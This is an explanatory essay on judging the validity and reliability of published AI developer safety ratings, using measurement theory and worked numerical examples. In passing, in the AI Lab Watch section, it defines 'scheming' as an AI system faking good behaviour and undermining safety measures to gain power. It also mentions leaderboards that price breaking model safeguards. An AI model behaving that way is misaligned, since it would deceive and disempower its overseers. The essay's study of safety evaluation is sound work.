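# How to tell whether an AI safety rubric is invalid or the developers it grades are failing

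## How are AI developers' safety grades produced, and what do they show?

AI safety ratings are published assessments of how well developers, the companies that build and release the largest AI models, manage the dangers of those models. Non-profits, a university group and one independent researcher have issued them, the earliest in 2023. Each rater uses a rubric, a set of written criteria, scales and weights that turns evidence about a developer into a number or a letter. Each criterion is called an indicator, such as whether outside experts test a model before release. Several of the rubrics rely on developers' safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from their models, such as help with building biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system.

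The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These low grades could mean that the companies manage risk badly, that the rubric asks for the wrong things or for more than any company could deliver, or both. The grades alone cannot show which, because a careless company graded on a sound rubric can get the same letter as a careful company graded on a poor one.

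### Scores, grades and ranks

The index gives each company a score, a letter grade and a rank, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. The score uses the American university scale for grade averages, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. Each letter grade covers a band of scores.

The published figures are consistent with rounding scores down to the nearest letter grade. Anthropic scored 2.66 and received a C+, although its score was closer to a B-, which is worth 2.7. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to 2.28 in the summer of 2026. That drop of 0.03 lowered its grade from a C+ to a C, but it ranked second both times.

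Letter boundaries that are too harsh would make the letters too low but wouldn't affect the scores or ranks. If all the graders were equally too strict, the scores would be too low as well, but the order of the companies would probably stay the same. A rubric that rewarded companies for having large publications teams would be worse, because it could put the wrong company first. Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. Z.ai is fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87, while third and fourth place are 0.69 apart. Press coverage tends to repeat the letters and ranks. For example, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with "only a C+" and that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth.

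### How the Future of Life Institute makes its index

The institute chose the nine companies by looking at a public leaderboard of model performance in April 2026, at continued investment in leading systems, and at geography, since it wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators, which it groups into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests that a company runs, or lets outsiders run, for dangerous capabilities in its current models.
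- Current Harms (9) includes the models' results on four sets of public safety tests, along with privacy, watermarking, the company's record of serious incidents and its military work.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the written risk policies.
- Existential Safety (4) deals with plans, internal controls and research for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) looks at the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
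- Information Sharing (10) takes in published technical specifications, voluntary pledges, incident reporting and the company's stance on regulation.

Most of the evidence is public and comes from research papers, policy documents, interviews, testimony, journalism and the technical reports that accompany models. Collection stopped on 3 June 2026. The institute also emailed a 35-question survey to the nine companies on 20 April, and five replied. Staff sorted the evidence and survey replies into a set of grading sheets for each domain, and added background notes on the laws and codes that apply in China, the European Union and several US states. The institute told its reviewers that these notes set no thresholds for any grade.

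Seven outside reviewers graded the companies. Most are professors of machine learning or specialists in governance, and one founded a youth-led advocacy group. Each reviewer took the domains closest to their expertise, read the sheets and gave every company one letter grade per domain. They graded against absolute standards described in the sheets, not on a curve. But the institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided how much a bug bounty, for example, should count relative to a trial of whether a model helps novices do harm. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. It publishes the reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential.

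| Developer | Score | Grade | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
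| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall score averages the domains equally, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten. If a reviewer also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each Existential Safety indicator would make up about 4.2% of the overall score and each Information Sharing indicator about 1.7%. Whistleblowing would account for an eighth of the score, because three of the four Governance indicators concern it. The real proportions are unknown because they depend on the reviewers' private weightings.

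The Existential Safety domain pulls down the overall grades. No company gets more than a D+ in it, and six of the nine get an F. Without that domain, Anthropic would average roughly 2.9, a B-, and would still rank first. How harsh the overall grades look therefore depends a good deal on whether they include preparation for systems beyond human ability, and how much weight it gets. The institute justifies including it by saying that leading researchers regard such planning as a pressing need, but acknowledges that the main governance frameworks do not explicitly address it.

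The Future of Life Institute says its index assesses "how responsibly the world's leading AI companies are developing and deploying advanced systems". That aim concerns companies' practices, but the evidence is a mix of test results for models, policy texts and signatures on voluntary pledges. The institute says it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. It also left out some things that matter, such as spending to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

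### Three other designs

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, grades developers on a much narrower basis. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers and disregarded everything else the companies publish. Their 65 weighted criteria adapt practices from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries, and fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. A framework earns 10% on a criterion it barely acknowledges, 50% if it addresses the criterion moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% only for exemplary treatment. Firm wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it. The paper prints the reasoning behind all 780 marks, so outsiders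 can dispute any of them. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still reach only 54%. The scores measure written commitments. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company can score well by promising outside audits and then hire weak auditors, while one with careful habits and a terse policy will score badly. The figures are also becoming outdated, because they use the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

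The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, measures only what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides its 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, into 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its distribution and use. Some bear directly on safety, such as whether the developer discloses the results of risk evaluations it ran before release. Many do not, such as whether it discloses how much water it used in the final training run or its five largest government contracts. Ten of the indicators are in the groups on a model's risks and the measures against them. The evidence comes from reports that companies write about themselves. Where a company sent none, the researchers compiled one from public material with some help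 from AI agents, as they did for six of the thirteen companies, including Anthropic (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the average was about 41. A low score is good evidence that a company discloses little. It is much weaker evidence of danger, because a developer can run a test without publishing it, and a transparent developer can publish worrying results.

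Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone. He collected public information on what companies were doing about catastrophic risks and scored them in seven categories. He weighted each category by how much it mattered for safety and how informative his criteria were about it. Risk assessment made up 27% of the total, and 21% was for preparing for "scheming", in which an AI system fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power. In July 2025 AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%, and no other company more than 5%. About 21 of Anthropic's 27 points came from risk assessment and support for safety research. Anthropic got 3% of the available marks for preparing for scheming.

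The site described the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" when launching that version of the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, but defended them in the comments as much better than nothing. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The percentages are probably best read as one well-informed person's estimate of how much of the desirable work each company had done, so comparisons between companies are easier to use than the absolute levels. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores don't cover what companies have done since.

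### Ratings of models rather than companies

Several newer ratings test the models directly. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI launched one that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably break a model's safeguards and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including when a user tries common tricks to get round a refusal, while still answering harmless ones. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), published the same month, reported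 on a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. The tracker found large differences between models, with the worst results among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

These tests measure a model's behaviour, so a company cannot raise its result by writing a better policy. But they cover much less. A model may refuse every dangerous request even though no one at the company that made it has the authority to stop a release, and the tests would not show that.

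## What would make a safety rubric invalid?

A safety rubric is invalid if its grades do not reflect the quality the rater says they measure. Measurement theorists call that quality the construct. For the AI ratings, it is something like how well a developer manages severe risks. Nobody can observe this directly, so a rater must infer it from documents, test results and other signs. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the grades as measures of the construct.

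Psychologists worked out the idea in the 1950s because personality tests had the same difficulty. An employer who gives job applicants a block puzzle can check whether those who score well later do the job well, but a test of anxiety has no comparable outcome to check it against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed checking such a test against a theory. A theory of anxiety predicts how anxious people will differ from others, and each prediction that holds for people who score high on the test makes it more likely that the test measures anxiety.

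### What a failed prediction shows

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of who is tense (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two, only anxiety would explain the whole pattern. Later writers call correlations with related measures convergent evidence, and the lack of correlation with unrelated ones discriminant evidence. An AI safety index needs both kinds. Its scores should correlate with other signs of careful practice, but not with the number of people a company employs to write papers.

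When a prediction fails, it is hard to know what to blame. Suppose that developers with low grades had no more serious incidents than developers with high ones. The index might not measure risk management. Or it might measure it well, and the theory linking risk management to incidents might be wrong because it ignores how many people use each model. Or the study might be poor, for instance because companies keep most incidents to themselves. Cronbach and Meehl compare a prediction to a bridge between the test and the theory, which is no use "unless one end is placed on solider ground". Anyone who blames the test therefore needs separate grounds for trusting the theory, and vice versa, but in AI safety neither the tests nor the theory are very solid yet.

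People who use a test should not assume it is valid without evidence. Until they have that evidence, its results can suggest what to investigate but should not settle a decision. This is a demanding standard for the AI ratings, but it doesn't clear the companies, because a lack of evidence for a low grade is not evidence of good practice.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) states that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". An index can therefore support one conclusion but not another. Anthropic's first place in the Future of Life Institute's index might be sound even if the company's C+ is too harsh. The index might also be a good guide to what companies publish but not to what they do.

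One way to check a test's validity is to see what coaching improves. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves their schoolwork, the test has some validity, but if it raises only the score, the test is a poor one. The Future of Life Institute offers a kind of coaching by listing ways each company could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". For example, it advises Z.ai to set up and publicise a whistleblower policy. If that led managers at Z.ai to act on warnings from staff, the company would deserve a higher score. If a lawyer drafted the policy in a week and nothing else changed, the higher score would count against the rubric.

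### What a rubric leaves out and what it lets in

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, named two ways a measure can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means the measure leaves out part of what it claims to cover. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores differ for reasons unrelated to what the measure is meant to assess. Messick thought every assessment suffers from both, so a critic who finds an example in an AI rating also has to show that the fault is large enough to change the grade before dismissing the rating.

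The Future of Life Institute's omission of security spending is a clear case of underrepresentation, since a thief who stole a model's weights could strip out its safeguards. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which applies validity theory to tests of AI agents, distinguishes evaluations that cover the full scope of their subject from those that cover "only an easily measurable subset". The omission could make a grade too low for a company with excellent security or too high for one with terrible security.

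Irrelevant variance can also raise or lower scores. Messick gives the example of a knowledge test written in difficult prose, which marks down pupils who know the subject but read badly. He calls this irrelevant difficulty. Irrelevant easiness occurs when a music student sits a sight-reading exam and already knows the piece. An AI developer might score lower because it has too few staff to fill in a 35-question survey, or higher because its policy writer knows the rater's vocabulary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar risk in studies of whether AI tools make people more capable, where fluent or wordy answers can raise scores without any gain in skill. A long, polished safety report could affect a reviewer in the same way.

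An invalid rubric can be too generous, in which case the companies' real practice is worse than their grades suggest. Critics of the low grades often overlook this possibility.

Cronbach and Meehl show how to make a rough estimate of contamination. Suppose that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge, and that a creativity test has a correlation of 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the non-random variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the same test has a correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, squaring it gives a tentative minimum of 36% for the relevant part. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.50 between an AI index's scores and the size of companies' publications teams would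 make at least 25% of the variation irrelevant, but only if team size has nothing to do with risk management. That is doubtful, since richer companies can afford both more writers and more testers. With nine companies, any such correlation would also be very uncertain.

Whether a criterion is irrelevant depends on how the rater defines the construct. Messick points out that skill in explaining mathematics is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers set out to assess. The same problem arises in the AI ratings, where reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic's military work. That criticism belongs in a rating of how responsibly a company behaves, but a reader who wants to know how well Anthropic guards against losing control of its models could fairly call it irrelevant.

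According to the Future of Life Institute, the ratings of the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own initiative. If the rubric is meant to measure how well a company's risks are controlled, the regulations should count, because they bind managers whether or not they care about safety. If it is meant to measure the company's own sense of responsibility, these grades are too high, even though they are low. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test works will persuade the first that it doesn't. Two people who disagree about an AI grade may likewise disagree about what it should measure, in which case more data about the company won't resolve their disagreement.

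Messick went further than most in treating the social effects of a test as part of its validity, but he counted harm against a test only when it came from one of the two faults. A developer's loss of customers after a low grade therefore doesn't show that the grade is invalid. Shepard (2016) argues that researchers should evaluate validity for particular uses of a test. For example, a journalist comparing companies needs the ranks to be right, whereas a regulator setting a legal minimum needs to know what level of practice each score stands for.

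### The reasoning behind one F

Education researchers had plenty of advice on how to gather each kind of validity evidence but little on which kind to gather, so they could choose whatever was convenient. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) proposed instead that researchers write out the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion, find the most doubtful assumption in that reasoning, and test it.

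Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to decide who may take calculus and who must first take a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra without much error, and that the pass mark is set at the right level. It also makes assumptions it may never state, for example that the remedial course works and that students who pass the test would gain little from the course. Even if the test measured algebra perfectly, the college could still be wrong to use it this way.

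*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, divides such reasoning into four inferences. The table applies them to xAI's F in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index.

| Inference | What it claims about xAI | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The evidence on xAI merits a score of 0.65, which is an F. | The evidence is accurate, the reviewers applied the standards as intended, and the six domains deserve equal weight. |
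| Generalisation | xAI would score about the same with other reviewers or other sensible indicators. | The result does not depend much on who sat on the panel or which 37 indicators the institute chose. |
| Extrapolation | xAI's poor results on paper and in model tests reflect poor practice inside the company. | Published documents, survey answers and model tests are a fair guide to what staff do. |
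| Implications | xAI's practice is unacceptable, and xAI or a regulator should change it. | An F marks a level of risk that is too high, and the proposed changes would reduce it. |

If any of these inferences fails, the conclusion loses its support. The last one is weak because xAI was only 0.05 short of a D-. Such a small margin makes the headline that three companies failed less certain, though it hardly affects the case that xAI does badly.

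The extrapolation is probably the weakest. The Future of Life Institute criticizes xAI because there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", but outsiders might also find no evidence if xAI had such a team and never described it. Other criticisms are better supported because they concern the content of xAI's own policy and test results. For instance, the institute says that no procedure connects a breach of xAI's risk thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

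One of the Future of Life Institute's main findings is that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say reassuring things that are at odds with their companies' conduct, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute means this as a criticism of the companies, but it is also a problem for its own index, which devotes one of its six domains to written safety frameworks. If companies' promises are better than their conduct, that domain's grades are too high.

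SaferAI's ratings avoid most of this problem because they cover only written commitments. This narrow scope makes the ratings easier to defend, but readers learn less of what they want to know.

### Whether there is one quality to measure

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects much of this framework. It argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) had already argued that a test is valid if the statement that its scores measure the attribute is true. People use evidence to find out whether a test is valid, but the evidence doesn't make it valid.

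This dispute matters in practice because critics of a safety index may say that nobody has validated it. That is a serious charge on Kane's account, which defines validity as the strength of the case for an interpretation, because hardly any case has been made. Borsboom's account leaves the question open, since a rubric can be valid before anyone has checked. Kane's and Messick's views have had more influence on professional testing standards. But Borsboom and colleagues are right that "unvalidated" and "invalid" mean different things, and critics of AI ratings sometimes treat an unvalidated rating as an invalid one.

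An overall safety grade may not meet their requirement that the attribute exist, because "safety" may not be a single quality. A company might test its models very well and treat whistleblowers badly. Still, the published grades tend to rise and fall together across domains. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic leads in five of its six domains and Mistral fails in five. A single underlying quality would produce that pattern, but so would a large publications team or a panel whose general impression of a company influenced every grade.

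The overall grade may work more like a cost-of-living index, which combines the prices of bread, rent and fuel without requiring that they share a hidden cause. Such a summary can be useful, but the raters choose its weights and have to defend them by explaining why each part matters.

Suppose a developer quietly stopped testing its models but left all its policies and old reports online. If its score stayed the same year after year, something other than its current practice would be causing the score.

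### Validity theory in AI evaluation

Computer scientists took up these ideas fairly late. Jacobs and Wallach did much to introduce them in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), which argued that qualities such as fairness, risk and creditworthiness are constructs, and that many harms come from a mismatch between the construct and the way a system measures it. In 2025 Wallach and colleagues set out four levels that every evaluation passes through, which *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises as a broad background concept, a "systematised" concept that specifies one meaning of it, a measuring instrument, and the resulting measurements. Researchers can test an instrument properly only after they have specified that meaning.

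The Future of Life Institute's background concept is responsible development, and its instrument is the grading sheets and the seven reviewers. Between them there should be a definition of the concept, but the list of domains and indicators largely has to serve as one, and each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters. SaferAI's ratings are stronger here because their criteria spell out one meaning of good risk management, borrowed from other high-risk industries. Anyone who thinks that is the wrong model for AI can therefore object to it.

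Most work since then has dealt with benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models' abilities or behavior. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen and colleagues proposed that researchers start from the claim they want to make about a model and then ask what evidence it needs, much as Kane does for exams. Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what matters* (2025) and found widespread weaknesses in how the benchmarks define and test what they are meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes from that review that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence for it. That conclusion is too strong for benchmarks that lack only the evidence, for the reason Borsboom and colleagues give.

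More recent papers focus on methods for assessing validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looks for convergent and discriminant evidence across 56 benchmarks, including safety benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues for using measurement theory's formal models because people need reliable estimates of a language model's abilities, and a reliable benchmark is only a means of getting them.

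This research matters for company ratings partly because some ratings, such as the Future of Life Institute's index, include benchmarks, and any flaws in the benchmarks carry over into the grades. It also bears on what raters should publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot properly examine a benchmark's validity without results for each question. SaferAI does well by that standard because it publishes the reasoning for every mark. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the reviewers disagreed.

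### How thermometers escaped the same circle

Checking whether a safety grade reflects a developer's practices requires another source of information about those practices, but if a trustworthy measure of them already existed, nobody would need the rubric.

Physicists once had this trouble with temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Instrument makers marked their thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal degrees, but liquids expand differently. NYU's lecture notes on the book, *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce Chang's figures, in which an alcohol thermometer showed 44°C and a water thermometer 26°C when a mercury one showed 50°C. All three agreed at 0°C and 100°C only because their makers had set them to. To choose between them, physicists had to know which liquid expanded evenly as it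 warmed, and that seemed to require a thermometer they already trusted. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that switching to gases didn't help at first, because checking that a gas behaved as the theory required also took a reliable thermometer.

Early users of thermometers got out of the circle gradually. In Cronbach and Meehl's account of the early steps, people first took mercury seriously because it rose when things felt hotter. Then they found that observers largely agreed on the reading, and that samples of one substance melted at nearly the same reading each time. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then people trusted the thermometer more than their sense of touch, even though touch had given them their first reason to trust it.

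In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without knowing the true temperature by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely, so he preferred air. The divergence showed that the mercury thermometers could not all be right, though agreement did not prove that the air thermometers were. Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast describes as beginning inquiry from an imperfect position and using the results to help correct that position.

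Psychologists also came to trust intelligence tests over the opinions that had first given the tests credibility. Cronbach and Meehl recall that psychologists first valued Binet's test because its scores tended to match teachers' opinions of their pupils. By the 1950s, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would ask what was distorting the teachers' judgment.

Expert opinion can serve as a first, rough check on an AI safety rubric. The rubric should at least get the easy cases right, such as scoring a developer that releases a model after it fails the company's own safety test below one that holds the model back. Raters could then look for indicators on which graders agree more closely than they do on their general impressions, and compare those indicators with harder evidence, such as what inspectors find inside a company or how much it costs to break its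 models' safeguards. They would drop or revise the indicators that did badly and test the new rubric on fresh evidence.

This will be harder than it was for Regnault, who could heat his instruments whenever he liked. There are only a handful of leading developers, and researchers can't assign them good or bad practices. Unlike a pan of water, developers can also read the rubric and have reasons to want a good grade.

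### Why people draw opposite conclusions from one grade

A low grade can be the fault of both the rubric and the developer, though people often argue as if it must be one or the other. The rubric can be good or bad and the developer careful or careless, so there are four possibilities. A made-up example shows how a low grade should change a reader's estimate of how likely each one is.

Suppose a reader gives a 25% chance to each of four possibilities: the rubric is valid and the developer's practice is poor, valid and good, invalid and poor, or invalid and good. If the rubric is valid, a developer has a 0.9 chance of a low grade with poor practice and a 0.1 chance with good practice. If the rubric is invalid, its grades are no better than a coin toss, so the chance is 0.5 either way. Multiplying each starting chance by the chance of a low grade gives 0.225, 0.025, 0.125 and 0.125. Dividing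 each by their sum, 0.5, gives the reader's new beliefs after seeing a low grade, which are 45%, 5%, 25% and 25%.

| | Practice is poor | Practice is good |
|---|---|---|
| **Rubric is valid** | The grade is correct: 25% → 45% | The grade is a rare mistake: 25% → 5% |
| **Rubric is invalid** | The grade is right by luck: 25% → 25% | The grade is unfair: 25% → 25% |

A low grade raises the chance that the developer's practice is poor from 50% to 70%, but leaves the chance that the rubric is invalid at 50%. A reader with no prior view of the developer expects a low grade half the time whether or not the rubric is valid, so a low grade doesn't help them judge whether the rubric is valid.

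The result changes if the reader already has a view of the developer. The next table uses the same chances of a low grade and assumes every reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the rubric is invalid.

| Reader's view before the grade | Chance that practice is poor | Chance that the rubric is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 50% → 70% | 50% → 50% |
| 90% sure that practice is good | 10% → 21% | 50% → 74% |
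| 90% sure that practice is poor | 90% → 95% | 50% → 38% |

A reader who trusts the developer is surprised by the low grade and mostly blames the rubric, while a reader who distrusts the developer sees a grade that matches their view and trusts the rubric more. Neither is reasoning badly, but they now disagree about the rubric more than before, even though they saw the same grade and agree on how rubrics work. The grade should still roughly double the first reader's estimate of the chance that the developer's practices are poor.

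The coin toss is the most questionable assumption, because many people who call a rubric invalid mean that it is too harsh and would give almost anyone a low grade. If an invalid rubric gives a low grade 90% of the time whatever the developer does, a single low grade can strengthen both suspicions: a reader who started with no opinion would be 64% sure that practice is poor and also 64% sure that the rubric is invalid.

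Showing that a rubric is invalid does not show that the developer's practices are good. A reader who had no opinion before the grade came out, and so put the chance of poor practice at 50%, would return to 50% after learning for certain that the rubric was worthless.

Separate evidence about the developer can help distinguish an invalid rubric from a failing developer, which the grade alone cannot do. Suppose an auditor who has never seen the rubric inspects the company and judges it correctly 80% of the time. After seeing the low grade, the reader who began with no opinion puts the chance of poor practice at 70% and the chance that the rubric is invalid at 50%. If the auditor also finds poor practice, the chance of poor practice rises to 90% and the chance of an invalid rubric falls to 40%. If the auditor finds good practice, they change to 37% and 66%.

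## Would another panel have given the same grades?

A grade is reliable if other competent graders would give much the same one. The Future of Life Institute picked seven reviewers for its summer 2026 index, but many other people could have done the job. If a different seven would have given Anthropic a B or a D, its C+ depends too much on who was on the panel.

### Reliability limits validity but doesn't guarantee it

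Unreliable grades can't be very valid, because luck in the choice of graders has nothing to do with how a company manages risk. Measurement theorists put reliability on a scale from 0, where differences in scores are all due to luck, to 1, where none are. The correlation between the scores and the quality they're meant to measure can't be higher than the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.49, for example, the correlation is at most 0.7, however good the rubric is in other ways.

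A highly reliable rubric can still be invalid, though. Everyone who ranked developers by the number of pages in their safety frameworks would get the same ranking, but it would be useless for judging their safety.

*Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) gives figures for an imaginary writing test that show how reliability and validity are related. Raters marking the same essay would agree fairly well, with a reliability of 0.71. But a student who writes one good essay may write a bad one next time, so even perfect marks for a single essay would have a squared correlation of only 0.63 with students' general writing ability. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.45, the squared correlation between one rater's marks and that ability. An examiner could raise the reliability by telling raters to count only spelling mistakes, but that would probably lower the 0.63.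 Measurement theorists call this the reliability–validity paradox.

Raters of AI companies face the same trade-off. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. The researchers used 30 yes-or-no indicators, partly to make the scoring less subjective, and acknowledged that this could leave out valuable information. A yes for "internal red-teaming", in which staff attack their own model to find its weaknesses, could mean a thorough programme or one that barely qualifies.

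### Separating harsh reviewers from unusual opinions

Reviewers can disagree in two ways. One may be harsher than the others on every company, or may have an unusually low opinion of one company in particular. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, measures these separately. If every reviewer grades every company, the variance of the individual grades (their average squared distance from the mean) splits into three parts:

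- C is the variance between companies, after averaging out the reviewers' differences.
- R is the variance between reviewers, some of whom are harsher or more lenient across the board.
- E is the remainder, which includes reviewers' particular views of particular companies as well as plain inconsistency.

Averaging the grades of n reviewers divides R and E by n but leaves C alone. The theory then gives two coefficients, both between 0 and 1:

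Generalizability coefficient, for rankings = C / (C + E/n)

Dependability coefficient, for absolute grades = C / (C + (R + E)/n)

R is missing from the first coefficient because a reviewer's general harshness doesn't affect a ranking. Suppose a panel is 0.3 grade points harsher on average than most experts would be. Every company loses 0.3, so the order and the gaps stay the same, but a company that deserved a B- gets a C+. The second coefficient is therefore lower than the first whenever reviewers differ in harshness. In Brennan's writing example, with three essays and two raters, the first is 0.74 and the second is 0.68.

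Neither coefficient can detect harshness that all eligible reviewers share. Suppose everyone the institute would consider inviting is stricter than, say, an aviation safety inspector, perhaps because of their known views on AI. The panel could then agree perfectly and still grade too low.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate these coefficients for its index. The following example is invented. It assumes that all seven reviewers graded every company, and that the variances are 0.7 for companies, 0.3 for reviewers and 0.35 for the remainder. The company figure is close to the variance of the nine published scores, about 0.72. The other two are guesses. They would mean that a typical reviewer is a little over half a grade point harsher or more lenient than average, and that reviewers' views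 of particular companies vary by a similar amount on top of that.

For rankings, the error is 0.35/7 = 0.05, and the coefficient is 0.7/0.75, or about 0.93. For absolute grades, the error is (0.3 + 0.35)/7 = 0.093, and the coefficient is about 0.88. The table also includes smaller panels and gives standard errors, the typical size of the error from the choice of reviewers.

| Reviewers | Coefficient for rankings | Coefficient for absolute grades | Standard error of one company's score | Standard error of the gap between two companies |
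|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The standard error of 0.30 is a whole step on the grading scale, such as from a C to a C+, even though both coefficients look excellent for seven reviewers. A 95% range for Anthropic's score would run from about 2.06 to 3.26, or from a C to a B. A second panel's scores would also contain errors, so its score for a company would typically differ from the first panel's by about 0.43.

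Some of the gaps between companies are much more reliable than others. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is 0.38, only 1.2 times the standard error of a gap. If the two companies were equally good, panels of seven would still produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. Anthropic's lead over xAI is 2.01, more than six times the standard error, so another panel would almost certainly put them in the same order. Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud is 0.01, which is too small to indicate which company is better.

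The institute could also have chosen different indicators, which may affect the grades more than the choice of reviewers. Brennan describes a Californian science assessment in which three raters marked pupils on five practical tasks, such as finding out why the fish in a lake were dying. The raters largely agreed, but pupils who did well on one task often did badly on another. Five tasks with three raters each gave a dependability of 0.70, while ten tasks with one rater each gave 0.80 from fewer marks. AI developers' results also vary across domains, with Anthropic's grades ranging from a D+ to a B+ and Alibaba Cloud's from an F to a C-, so adding good indicators might improve the index more than adding reviewers.

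### What the raters disclose about agreement

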